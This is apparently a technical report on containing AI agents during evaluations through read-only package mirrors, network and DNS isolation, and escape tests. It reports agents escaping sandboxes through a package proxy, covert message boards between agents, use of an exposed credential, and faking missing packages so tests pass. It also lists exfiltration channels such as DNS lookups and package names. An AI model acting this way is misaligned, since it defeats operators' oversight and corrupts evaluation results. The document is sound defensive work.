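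An analyzer with no internet connection can miss malicious behavior. Some malware first downloads its main program from the attacker's server, and according to *PyFEX*, an ordinary analyzer may see the malware stop as soon as the connection fails. Operators can simulate a network that answers the malware's requests. An attempt to contact an unexpected address during installation is usually reason enough to reject a package.

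### Scanning stored packages again

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026, using a script that requested a dependency without fixing its version. Neither scans nor reviewers could catch the attack beforehand, because the malicious version didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish it after the review, and the next run would install it unless a complete lockfile fixed the version.

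A package may be found malicious after it has been mirrored, and a disconnected mirror keeps its copy even when the registry removes the release. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious npm versions from other mirrors after npm had deleted them. Operators should compare the mirror's contents with new advisories every day or so, which takes little effort, and repeat the code scans when the scanner improves. Old scanners also get worse at finding new malware. One machine-learning detector in Guo and colleagues' study found 87 percent of the malware from 2021 but only 39 percent of that from 2023, after attackers had switched to simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages.

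If a later scan finds a malicious file, operators have to remove it from the mirror and work out which runs installed it. Those runs may have produced false results, and programs saved from them may still contain the malware.

### What scanning adds to containment

A package for sending web requests, scanning a network or compiling code can contain no malicious code and still help an agent that is trying to escape. A malware scanner is right to approve it because the package's author had no bad intent, but the risk here comes from what the agent intends to do with it.

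Operators could instead try to exclude packages based on what they can do. Packj's static mode works roughly this way, and it flagged 86 percent of the popular packages in Guo and colleagues' test. A mirror without those packages would be useless for most tasks, and the agent could still write the missing functions itself. Some cyber evaluations also need network tools. Operators can leave out a specialized attack tool that no task needs without affecting any task, but this only slows down a capable agent.

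Vulnerability matching is more useful when operators apply it to the software around the sandbox. For example, it can flag an Artifactory version with published flaws, but it can't detect the unreported flaws that OpenAI's agents found.

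## How is a read-only mirror built and checked?

After scanning, operators have a set of approved files and a lockfile with their hashes. They must then put the files on a server that agents can reach, without letting agents change the files or use the server as a route to the internet. Operators can do this for Python packages with just pip, a signing tool and an ordinary web server.

### From lockfile to mirror

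The work has eight steps:

1. Download exactly the files in the lockfile, on a machine with internet access.
2. Compare each file's hash with the lockfile.
3. After the scans, write a manifest (a list of every approved file with its size and hash) and sign it.
4. Move the files, the manifest and the signature to the isolated network by a route that carries data only inward.
5. Check the signature there, then check every file against the manifest.
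6. Generate index pages from the checked files.
7. Serve the pages and files from a read-only disk.
8. Set the mirror as the only registry in the sandbox's image.

For the earlier example with packages A, B and C, pip can do the first two steps in one command:

```
pip download --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary :all: \
    -r lock.txt -d files
```

pip chooses files that suit the machine it runs on, so operators should run this inside a copy of the sandbox's image. Other download tools need more care. Cylab's *Create a local Python pip repository* uses a tool called pypi-mirror, which fetches a package by name along with its dependencies and so may choose versions that nobody locked. The downloader in Posit's *Air-Gapped Package Manager*, a guide to a commercial package server, reads only names and version limits from the list it is given. Operators who use either tool have to compare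 the hashes with the lockfile themselves.

A manifest for the example could look like this, with invented hashes and sizes:

```
release 2026-10-01
5b1e...    48210  files/a-1.0-py3-none-any.whl
c07a...   112904  files/b-3.1-py3-none-any.whl
91d4...  2304118  files/c-1.5-cp312-cp312-manylinux_2_28_x86_64.whl
```

Without a signature on the manifest, anyone who replaced a file in transit could also replace its hash. Operators sign the manifest with a private key and check the signature on the isolated side with a public key installed there beforehand. It is better to keep the private key on the machine that records the scan results, so that the signature also marks approval. The machine that downloads packages shouldn't hold the key, because it is the most exposed to the internet.

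Posit suggests using removable media, such as a USB drive, for the transfer. In a cloud, operators can use a storage area that the connected side can write to and the isolated side can only read. If the mirror could write there too, an agent that took over the mirror could leave data for the connected side to pick up.

The second check has to look for extra files as well as altered ones. Common hashing tools check only the files on the list, so they miss any unlisted package. Extra files can appear by accident. For example, Posit's downloader never removes files from earlier downloads, and Posit recommends starting with an empty directory whenever the selection changes.

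### Layouts for Python, npm and Debian

A Python mirror consists of the package files and one small web page per package:

```
2026-10-01/
  files/
    a-1.0-py3-none-any.whl
    b-3.1-py3-none-any.whl
    c-1.5-cp312-cp312-manylinux_2_28_x86_64.whl
  simple/
    index.html
    a/index.html
    b/index.html
    c/index.html
```

The page for C contains one link, to C's wheel. When an agent runs `pip install c`, pip fetches that page, checks from the wheel's file name that it suits the sandbox, and downloads it. The mirror has no page for an unlisted package, so the server returns a "not found" error. The pages are static files, so they need no database or registry software. bandersnatch, PyPI's official mirroring tool, also produces static files that any web server can deliver, according to *Package manager mirroring* (2026). Such a mirror lacks PyPI's dynamic functions, but bandersnatch's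 *Mirroring tool that implements the client (mirror) side of PEP 381* confirms that it has what package installation needs.

With a simple static index, pip has to download whole wheels while it resolves dependencies, because the index lacks the separate small files in which PyPI lists each wheel's requirements. The documentation for velodex, a Python package server, describes this limitation. The extra downloading hardly matters for a small selection of packages on a fast internal network.

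npm expects a JSON file for each package, listing its versions, their dependencies and the addresses and hashes of their archives. For a JavaScript package called E, the layout is:

```
2026-10-01/npm/
  e/
    index.json
    -/e-2.3.0.tgz
```

The web server needs a rule that returns `index.json` when npm requests `e`. The file should list only the versions on the mirror, and its `latest` label must point to one of them, because `npm install e` requests the version with that label. Operators should also turn off npm's audit setting, which is on by default. It sends the registry a list of the installed packages for a security check, and a read-only mirror rejects that request.

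Debian packages come with a chain of checks. A signed file called `InRelease` holds the hash of a `Packages` file, which in turn holds the hash of every package:

```
2026-10-01/debian/
  dists/trixie/InRelease
  dists/trixie/main/binary-amd64/Packages.gz
  pool/main/f/ffmpeg/ffmpeg_(version)_amd64.deb
```

Debian's package manager, apt, checks this chain, so it can detect a changed package even if the mirror is untrustworthy. Selecting only some packages changes the `Packages` file, so Debian's signature no longer matches. According to *Package manager mirroring*, aptly checks Debian's signature during the download and then signs the operators' version with their own key. New signatures also help with frozen copies, because some of Debian's own `InRelease` files have an expiry date, after which apt rejects them.

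The image then needs one setting for each installer:

```
# /etc/pip.conf
[global]
index-url = https://mirror.internal/2026-10-01/simple/

# ~/.npmrc
registry=https://mirror.internal/2026-10-01/npm/
audit=false

# /etc/apt/sources.list
deb [signed-by=/usr/share/keyrings/mirror.gpg] https://mirror.internal/2026-10-01/debian trixie main
```

uv doesn't read pip's configuration file, so it needs the address separately. The example configuration in Novita AI's *Why Agent-Driven Package Installs Are a Supply Chain Risk* also has a `trusted-host` line, which makes pip accept a server without a valid certificate. Operators can do without it by adding the mirror's certificate to the image. An agent can change any of these settings, but in a closed network that only breaks its own installations.

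### Read-only in four respects

Many servers described as read-only only reject uploads. A mirror for agent runs should also have read-only file storage, accept only read requests, hold credentials that only allow reading, and prevent one run from leaving traces for the next.

The mirror's disk has to be made read-only from outside the server. If the server's own operating system mounted the disk as read-only, an agent with administrator rights on the server could remount it as writable. If the server is a virtual machine, its host can attach the disk as read-only, and the machine can't override that. The server can keep temporary files in memory, which is cleared when it stops.

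The server should accept only GET and HEAD requests, which read data, and answer all others with an error. This stops ordinary uploads, but a GET or HEAD request still contains text that the agent chooses, such as the requested address. On a disconnected mirror, that text ends up in the server's log. The log should go to a separate machine that no sandbox can read, and people or programs that process it should treat its contents as untrusted.

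A mirror of public packages needs no user accounts, administrator password or package-signing key, and sandboxes can use it without logging in. If it uses encrypted connections, it must hold the private key for its certificate. An agent that stole this key could pose as the mirror to other runs, so the key should be valid only for the mirror. Cloud machines can often also request credentials from an internal address, and operators should block the mirror from reaching that address.

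Traces are the hardest to remove. OpenAI's agents wrote their second message board in folder names. Download counts can also carry messages if agents can read them, and velodex, for example, keeps such counts and has a statistics page. Two simultaneous runs could signal each other by slowing down a shared server. Giving each run a fresh copy of the server prevents all of this, and a static web server is small enough to make that practical.

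### No route in the network

The velodex guide *Serve a restricted or air-gapped network* describes an offline mode in which the server never contacts its upstream registry and returns an error for anything it doesn't hold. As with Artifactory's settings, an agent that takes over the server can turn this mode off, or bypass the package software and open its own connection.

The surrounding network therefore has to block every connection that the mirror tries to start, except to the machine that collects its logs. Apart from sending logs, the mirror only needs to accept connections from sandboxes on one port and reply to them. These rules should be set in a firewall or cloud network that the mirror has no permission to change. *Agent Sandboxing*, from OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, argues that with such a rule in place, even an exploit of an unknown flaw has nowhere to connect.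 This holds only if none of the permitted internal addresses belongs to another service with an internet connection.

Name lookup is an easily overlooked way for data to enter or leave the sandbox. Programs use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as `pypi.org` into a numeric address. If an internal DNS server has no record of a name, it normally forwards the query to outside servers, and the query eventually reaches one run by the domain's owner. The owner sees the name and chooses the answer, so the two sides can exchange data even though the sandbox never connects to an outside machine. Northflank, a cloud company, warns that an agent with unrestricted DNS can use it to send data out.

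A sandbox with a mirror needs to look up only the mirror's name. Its DNS server can hold that name and return an error for every other query, without forwarding any. Operators can also write the mirror's IP address into the sandbox's image and provide no DNS. The mirror needs the same restriction, because otherwise an agent that took it over could look up outside names from there.

### Four designs compared

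| Design | Outward path | Writable state | Software exposed to attack | Freshness | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of public registries | Direct, to every allowed host | Accounts and packages on the public registry | The filter that checks requests | Current | None |
| Pull-through proxy | Through the proxy | The cache, and often uploads and accounts | A full registry manager | Almost current | Packages requested so far |
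| Disconnected mirror | None through the mirror | None, if it is read-only in all four respects | A web server for static files | Date of the last copy | One copy for all runs |
| Packages built into the run's image | None | The run's own disk, which operators delete | Nothing beyond the sandbox | Date of the last image | A copy in every image |

An allowlist takes the least work but contains the agent least effectively. Docker notes that the network filter in its agent sandboxes restricts which domains a program can contact but doesn't inspect what the program sends. The nonprofit research organization METR evaluates AI agents on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that the network settings for one of Hawk's sandbox types can't stop data from going to an allowed host, for example as an upload to a package index. By default, a newer and stricter proxy in Hawk passes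 only read requests to the named hosts, with at most one byte of content, but METR points out that the address and headers of such a request can still carry information out.

A pull-through proxy puts one more program between the agent and the internet, and OpenAI's agents broke through that program. The proxy is a reasonable choice for human developers, who need new packages every day and whom the company has some reason to trust.

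Building the packages into the image is the safest option because it adds no server. In an evaluation, though, preinstalled libraries are a hint about how to solve the task, and the agent doesn't have to show that it can choose and install its own dependencies. Large libraries may also take up space in hundreds of images.

Operators can avoid the first two problems by putting wheel files in the image without installing them. Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* gives the command for installing from such a folder:

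```
pip install --no-index --find-links=/tmp/wheelhouse SomeProject
```

`--no-index` makes pip ignore all registries, and `--find-links` specifies the folder to use instead. The agent still selects and installs packages, but without a server. The folder can include some packages that the task doesn't need, so that its contents reveal less about which ones it does. If many tasks share the same packages, the sandboxes can mount one read-only disk instead of storing a copy in each image.

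For tasks that use one language and a few dozen packages, a folder like this is probably the best choice. A mirror is worthwhile when tasks use several installers or agents should see a normal registry. If operators expect an agent to test its limits, an allowlist or a connected proxy is hard to justify.

### A full copy or a selection

According to velodex's *From bandersnatch*, all of PyPI takes up 41.8 terabytes (TB). Posit says only that PyPI needs more than 20 TB. Copying 41.8 TB at one gigabit per second would take almost four days.

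| Copy | Storage |
|---|---|
| All of PyPI | 41.8 TB |
| Selection from PyPI with deep-learning libraries | 500 GB or more |
| Selection from PyPI without them | About 50 GB |
| CRAN, the main registry for the language R, without prebuilt packages | At least 120 GB |

The figures for selections and CRAN are Posit's planning advice for a whole organization. A single task's mirror is usually much smaller, although one deep-learning library can take up several gigabytes.

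A full copy of npm is awkward to maintain. Mirroring tools used to follow a continuous feed of changes from the registry, but GitHub, npm's owner, announced in February 2025 that it would replace the feed with one that clients read in pages. *Package manager mirroring* reports that thousands of packages were missing from the new feed. A selected mirror doesn't need either feed, because the lockfile already lists every file it needs.

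A full copy of a registry rarely lacks a package, and operators don't have to predict what agents will want. But nobody can review millions of files, so the copy includes any malware the registry held that day. It can also contain benchmark answers, because many benchmarks ask an agent to fix a bug in an old version of an open-source project, and a full copy of PyPI includes later versions with the fix. An agent could download one and copy the fix. OpenAI reports that most cheating in its training runs involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. Operators should therefore leave later releases of the project under test off the mirror, which is easy when they choose which packages to include.

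### Acceptance tests

Operators can't assume that a sandbox is offline. E2B, a hosted service, gives every sandbox internet access unless the customer turns it off (*Internet access*), and Anthropic didn't know that some of its test sandboxes were online. The tests below should run with the agent's image, user account and network.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Install the whole lockfile with strict hash checking | Success, with exactly the locked versions |
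| Install a real public package that isn't on the mirror | A quick "not found" error |
| Upload a harmless package to the mirror | An error, and no change in the mirror's files |
| Install a locked package after altering its file on a test copy of the mirror | A hash error |
| Connect to an outside address by number | No connection over either version of the internet protocol, IPv4 or IPv6 |
| Look up an outside name | No lookup reaches the outside DNS server |
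| Repeat the last two tests from the mirror | The same results |
| Leave marked files and requests in one run, then search for the marks in the next | No marks |

A slow failure in the second test is a warning sign because the installer or the server may be waiting for a reply from the internet. The tests run from the mirror show what an agent could do after taking over the server.

An error message alone is weak evidence that the sandbox blocks outside connections, because the test program may be missing or the outside machine may be down. Operators should first run each outside test from an ordinary connected machine to confirm that it works. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* recommends contacting only outside machines that the operators run themselves. They can then check those machines' logs for anything that got out.

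A simple DNS lookup can also seem to succeed even though no query left the network. This happens on two of Hawk's networks, where the host machine answers a sandbox's lookups with placeholder addresses instead of real ones. To test DNS, operators should look up a random name under a domain of their own and check whether their DNS server received the query. They should use a new name each time, because a cache may still hold an earlier one and could answer without contacting their server.

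METR says that Hawk doesn't yet run an automatic escape test before a cyber evaluation, and advises users to check that the final network configuration allows only what they intended. That check catches a wrong setting, but not a firewall that fails to apply a correct one. OpenAI is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work. Teams without such programs can test their controls with a script before every batch of evaluations and after every network change. Once written, the script takes minutes to run.

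### Updates and rollback

Changing a mirror while agents are using it can break an installation halfway through. Debian's official mirroring tool copies new packages before the lists that mention them, so that apt never finds a reference to a file that hasn't arrived. Even so, a run could get one set of versions in the morning and another in the afternoon.

Operators avoid this by building each update as a complete new copy in its own directory. They repeat all eight steps, run the acceptance tests and the task's known solution against the new copy, and then direct new runs to it. In the layouts above, the address includes the release date, so a run that began with the 1 October copy keeps using it until the run ends. Similarly, aptly saves the state of a mirror as a snapshot and can switch from one snapshot to another in a single step.

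The index should also be rebuilt from scratch each time. In Saturn Cloud's *Host a Private PyPI Index*, operators edit the package list and rerun a job that regenerates the index, so packages they removed from the list also disappear from the index. Whole copies needn't take much extra space, because two releases can share identical files.

To roll back, operators point new runs to the previous directory. They don't need internet access because the old files and signed manifest are still there. But the old copy also contains any package they have since removed as malicious, and the manifest's signature is still valid. Operators should keep a list of withdrawn releases and check it before any rollback. They should also record which release was used with each evaluation result, so they can compare scores and find affected runs if a package later turns out to be harmful.

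The mirror's software needs updates on a different schedule from its packages. Posit recommends testing a new server version on a separate isolated machine before installing it on the one in use. Posit also lets operators update its data on known vulnerabilities without changing any packages, which suits an evaluation whose packages must stay the same for months.

### What evaluation teams document

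The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating AI models. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, also from AISI, presents three plugins that run an agent's commands in Docker containers, on a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that share the work of running containers) or in full virtual machines. Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model. AISI rates isolation separately for the tools an agent may use, the protection of the host machine, and access to the network. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the plugins.

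UK AISI's announcement, *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect*, doesn't cover where sandboxes get their packages. It says the institute designed the Kubernetes plugin around its own infrastructure, so other teams may have to adapt it.

Sandboxes in METR's Hawk start without internet access. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that each attempt at a task gets a new container, disk, DNS service and set of network rules, which Hawk deletes afterward. This nearly meets the requirement that one run leave nothing for the next. Hawk installs the evaluation program's Python packages in a separate process outside the sandbox. That process has open internet access and a temporary login for the model service, so a malicious package there could do more damage than one inside the sandbox.

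When an agent has to install packages during a run, METR's examples allow access to two public registry sites, `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` (which holds PyPI's files), though METR's proxy limits what the agent can send to them. Neither of METR's two pages mentions a disconnected package mirror or a signed manifest. METR may use either without saying so publicly, and tasks whose images already contain their packages don't need a mirror.

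Benchmarks mostly use prebuilt images, as *SWE-bench Goes Live!* and *BeyondSWE* do, and Poolside stored copies of some tasks' outside dependencies. These methods supply the right packages but don't by themselves restrict network access, so a team that runs someone else's benchmark image still has to set the network rules and test them.

### What remains exposed

A static web server has far less code than a registry manager, but the code that interprets an agent's requests can still contain flaws. An agent that took over a well-isolated mirror would get no internet connection, credentials or writable disk, but it could send altered packages to other runs that used the same server. Hash checks against a lockfile that didn't come from the mirror would catch these packages, unless the agent in the other run skipped the checks. With a separate server for each run, the agent could affect only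 its own run.

A more serious weakness is that ordinary containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on. According to AWS Labs' *Agent sandbox*, these containers don't protect against kernel attacks, and an agent that succeeded in one could reach whatever the machine can reach. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers before one got out through Artifactory. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code.

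Hawk's strict level separates the sandbox from the shared kernel with either gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, or a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Neither can give a sandbox access to a GPU, which many machine-learning tasks need. METR runs the part of a task that needs a GPU in an ordinary container, which gives weaker protection, and suggests compensating with measures such as closer monitoring or a dedicated machine.

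Even with a well-built mirror, an agent can reach outside the sandbox through other services. The program that runs the evaluation reads output from the sandbox, and AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack the program through that output. Some model providers also offer web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises treating these tools as network access and leaving them off in high-risk evaluations, unless the evaluation is about them.

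## What happens when a task needs something the mirror lacks?

Operators fill a mirror before they know how an agent will approach the task, so eventually an agent will request a package that isn't there. The agent may then find another method, fail, write a fake version of the package, or look for a different source.

### The realism objection

Capable agents choose their own tools, as programmers do. If an agent would normally use a library that the operators didn't think of, a closed set of packages forces it to use a less familiar one or write the code itself. Its score then depends partly on how well the operators predicted which packages it would use. In a test of dangerous abilities, this is also a safety problem, because a score that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

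The best measurements come from grading finished work. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and reran the tests with fewer packages available. For 11 tasks in the language Go, they built a cache that held only the packages the reference solution needed. Of 15 accepted solutions to seven of these tasks, six failed every time. All six passed once the researchers added the packages they used. On one task, three models had each chosen a version of the semver library that wasn't in the cache.

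The researchers picked those 11 tasks because each reference solution updated a dependency, so the six failures don't show how common the problem is. In a broader sample, they switched off the network but kept each task's original image, and none of 59 accepted Go solutions failed. Because the sample is small, the true failure rate could still be almost 5 percent. Neither experiment shows what an agent would have done if it had met the restriction while working, when it might have picked another library and passed.

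Open access can distort scores in the other direction. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, blocks internet access because 31 percent of runs in an earlier version retrieved the original change, which contained the answer. Package services can also leak answers. Ding and colleagues cite a report that agents used Go's package proxies to retrieve code from GitHub.

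*ICAE-Bench* (2026) lets agents install anything from the internet while they work, but runs the tests in a fresh container that has none of those installations and may have no network. The agent therefore has to record every dependency in its files. This setup is realistic and catches undeclared packages, but it doesn't contain the agent while it works.

### Did OpenAI need a live proxy?

OpenAI says some of its training and evaluation work needed packages or web pages, and that it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading packages. He would have agents ask people or other agents outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only location.

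Keirstead is right that an agent can install packages without a live connection, but reviewing requests during a run would be slow. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If just 1,000 of them made one request each, and a reviewer spent ten minutes per request, the reviews would take about 167 hours. Agents could review requests faster, but text from the agent under test might mislead them.

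OpenAI's stated reasons explain why agents needed packages, but not why the packages had to be fetched during the run. A live proxy is easier to justify in training, where new tasks appear constantly, than in an evaluation, where the tasks are fixed and operators can prepare for them.

### Blocked tasks and escape attempts

A defender of live access could also argue that a fixed mirror blocks more tasks, and that blocked agents are the ones that try to escape. OpenAI's data seem to support this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that each ask an agent to turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be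 discussed as any other.

But the agents had a working package service throughout, so missing packages don't explain the pattern. METR reports that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, meaning nobody could exploit the target through the specified flaw. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ExploitGym* that some of their tasks may be impossible in this way, and they don't have a reference solution for every task. In their own experiments, agents could install packages from PyPI and Ubuntu, but all the models together solved only 239 tasks.

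Nobody knows how many of the 198 tasks are impossible. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, abstatisticalconsulting estimates that only 60 to 70 percent can be solved. OpenAI's count implies that models have solved 78 percent. The two figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's setup didn't check whether an agent had used the intended flaw. Some of the tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible.

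Time is another possible explanation. Agents with higher reasoning settings, which let them think for longer, joined the message board more often. Hard tasks also keep agents busy for longer, so agents working on them had more time to find the board.

The blocked training tasks of May 2026 lacked files rather than packages. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach, though OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. After long reasoning, the agent tried and failed to get online through the package server. On 12 May, the note that started the message board asked for a protein database file. The next day another agent, which had web access, needed the same file. It couldn't find the file through public searches, so it used someone else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face. Web access didn't prevent misconduct in that case,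 and a package mirror wouldn't have supplied the file.

OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. Some were rewarded for probing, so training may have taught them to do it. OpenAI does not report a test that isolates the effect of a missing package. Such a test would run the same tasks in a sealed sandbox, with and without the package, and compare the number of escape attempts.

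### Five remedies

Operators can reduce the number of blocked tasks and give agents something acceptable to do when they are blocked.

| Remedy | Main cost | New channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trial runs that record what solutions install | Extra runs, and a package list that favors the models in the trial | The trial sandbox may need internet access |
| A margin of common packages | More files to scan and store | None |
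| A clear refusal message | Some agents may give up on tasks they could solve | The agent's report, if it can write freely |
| Requests reviewed between runs | Staff time and repeated runs | Requests carry text out, and approvals can carry signals to later runs |
| Removal of unsolvable tasks | A narrower test | None |

**Trial runs.** The semver case shows why operators shouldn't rely on the reference solution alone. They can have several models and people attempt each task, and log every package and version each attempt installs. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* uses the commands that the original developer's agent ran, ranked by frequency, as initial evidence of which tools the project needs. Operators should also log what programs load as they run. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) distinguishes hidden dependencies, which a program needs but doesn't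 declare, from phantom ones, which it declares but doesn't need.

A trial with internet access should use people or models that operators have little reason to fear. Each package in the log still has to be pinned and scanned.

The mirror should include extra popular packages, because they cover many needs that no trial revealed. It should hold several versions of each, since the semver solutions failed for lack of a version. This adds only a modest amount of scanning because many tasks can share the same packages.

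**A clear refusal message.** When pip can't find a package, its error doesn't say whether the name is wrong, the server is broken or the operators left the package out. The task's instructions can explain this beforehand:

> Packages come only from the internal mirror. If one is missing, that is deliberate, and you may not get it from anywhere else. Continue without it, or stop and report its name. Do not present a substitute as the real package.

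*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, tested similar instructions on agents that set up software projects. Each test project needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get. Without a rule, agents using a setup tool called SetupX faked the package in all 16 runs so that the project's tests passed. Adding a rule against faking to the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. Matter then built a simpler agent that had both the rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. It didn't fake the package in any of 16 runs with two models.

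With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 17 percent. The remedy also didn't work in another tool, Repo2Run, until Matter replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. Operators should count an honest stop separately from a failure, because an agent that scores zero for both has little reason to stop.

Letting agents end a run early may lower their scores, however. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often quit early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. It solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. A test of maximum ability could let agents report a missing package without ending the run.

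**Requests reviewed between runs.** This keeps Keirstead's reviewers but removes the live connection. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. The agent enters a package name and version in a form with no space for other text.
2. The form confirms receipt, and the agent continues without the package.
3. After the whole batch of runs has ended, operators combine the requests and remove duplicates.
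4. They confirm that each package is genuine and useful, then resolve, pin and scan it.
5. They add the approved packages to a new mirror release and run every model in the comparison again.

An agent can hide a message in the name of a package it requests, so operators should treat requests as untrusted text. They should also check names against a downloaded list of the registry's packages, because an online lookup would send the agent's text to an outside server. An agent could also signal to later runs through its choice of packages, because approved packages appear on the next mirror. Operators can make this harder by approving only packages that several runs requested or that a person can justify from the task. Agents that already share a hidden channel could still coordinate their requests.

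**Removal of unsolvable tasks.** For its speed tests of agents that operate a computer, *cua-speedrun* (2026) removed tasks that needed live public websites from the OSWorld benchmark. Three people reviewed each task independently, and a task stayed only if all three agreed. They kept 295 of 369 tasks, including some that needed fixed files that operators could download during setup. This cut the benchmark by a fifth, and it no longer tests how agents handle live sites.

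Where a reference solution exists, operators can run it on the mirror and repair or remove any task where it fails. Impossible tasks are harder to remove from ExploitGym. Dropping all 198 unsolved tasks would eliminate them, but it would also eliminate any that only a stronger model could solve, which evaluators most need as models improve. An expert could review the unsolved tasks, and operators could run the doubtful ones only in their most tightly sealed sandboxes.

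### Live allowlists

Some agent sandboxes avoid most missing packages by allowing connections to named public registries. For their own ExploitGym experiments, Wang and colleagues used a proxy that let agents install Ubuntu and PyPI packages and fetch the tools for building Google's JavaScript engine. It blocked all other outside addresses.

NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a narrower version in the company's OpenShell sandbox. Operators list the registry's addresses and the programs that may contact them, so pip and uv can reach PyPI but the agent's own program can't.

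A list of permitted programs still has the weaknesses of other allowlists. The agent still decides what pip requests, so it can send information out in package names or download a later release of the project it has to repair. OpenShell can also direct installers to an internal registry. If that registry is a disconnected mirror, the list adds protection without opening a route to the outside network.

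### Reporting package access

Benchmarks differ widely in what they allow. According to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), none of the benchmarks it surveyed enforces network isolation, and SWE-bench leaves the decision to whoever builds the agent's software. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro keep the network on during grading because some Go tasks download packages then, as Ding and colleagues note. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from quite different tests. A report of results should state:

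- what the agent could reach during setup, its own work and grading
- which mirror release it used, or which registries were on the allowlist and when the runs took place
- what the instructions said about missing packages and about stopping
- how many package requests the mirror refused, on which tasks, and how those runs ended
- which tasks the operators removed, and why

Wang and colleagues describe their allowlist in only a few sentences. Counting refused requests takes more work, but it puts a rough limit on the mirror's effect. Suppose a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, and the mirror refused a request in eight of the failed runs. If the mirror affected no other runs, full access would have raised the score to 68 at most. Another model that solved 65 tasks with live access to PyPI isn't clearly better, because the missing packages may account for the gap, or that model may have downloaded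 some of the answers. To rank the two models, operators would have to run both on the same mirror.

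## How can uploaded datasets and templates run code?

Agents often need datasets and model files as well as packages. Evaluation teams usually get them from a model hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. Whether a file acts as a program depends on the software that opens it. For example, Python runs a script that a text editor would only display. Some software for loading datasets and models also runs instructions contained in the files, with all the permissions of the user who started the software. Blocking install scripts and source packages doesn't prevent this, because the instructions run later, when a program loads the file.

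Datasets and templates are often loaded outside the sandbox. The program that runs an evaluation typically reads its tasks from a dataset, and the server that runs the model fills in the prompt templates. Both may hold credentials that the sandbox lacks.

### Loading scripts

A loading script is a Python program that an author stores with a dataset to turn the original files into rows. Suppose a dataset of film reviews has 50,000 text files, with each reviewer's rating in the file name. A short script can open the files, take the ratings from their names and put the reviews and ratings in a two-column table. This saves users from doing the work themselves, but a script can also do anything else Python can, such as read passwords from the user's home folder.

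The safe alternative is for the dataset's author to run the script once and publish the resulting table. Hugging Face recommended this after people abused scripts on its website. According to its page *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face turned off its online viewer for datasets with scripts and advised authors to use table formats such as CSV, which is plain text, or Parquet, which is compact binary.

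Hugging Face's datasets library, which many benchmarks use to load their data, stopped running loading scripts in version 4.0.0 and dropped `trust_remote_code`, the setting users had used to approve them. Loading a dataset that still relies on a script now causes an error. In the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user got this error with a well-known language dataset. Someone suggested loading a copy without a script from another account, or going back to an older version of the library.

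Downgrading the `datasets` library below version 4.0.0 allows dataset scripts to run again. Operators can do this by accident if they resolve an old benchmark's packages as of a past date, because the resolver may choose one of those older versions. A copy of the dataset without a script is a better choice, but operators should compare it with the original because someone else made it.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, can still run Python code from a model's repository if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, because authors often publish new kinds of model before the library includes them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in transformers 5.2.0 that let a malicious repository run code even when the user had set it to `False`. The part of the library that loads LightGlue, an image-matching model, took the value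 from the model's configuration file instead of using the user's setting. A later version removed remote code from LightGlue, according to DepScope, a site that lists software changes.

Operators can avoid depending on this setting by excluding Python files when they copy a model to the mirror. A model that needs its own code will then fail to load, and operators can review that code as they would a package.

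### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many older model files use it. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. For the date 1 October 2026, the instructions are to import Python's date type and call it with the stored year, month and day. That is harmless, but the same kind of instruction can call other functions, including ones that run commands. This kind of weakness is called insecure deserialization.

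*BC-Breaking Change*, from the developers of PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, calls loading pickle files "inherently unsafe". It cites a ByteDance intern who attacked training on a large cluster by hiding code in checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has accepted only approved functions and types by default.

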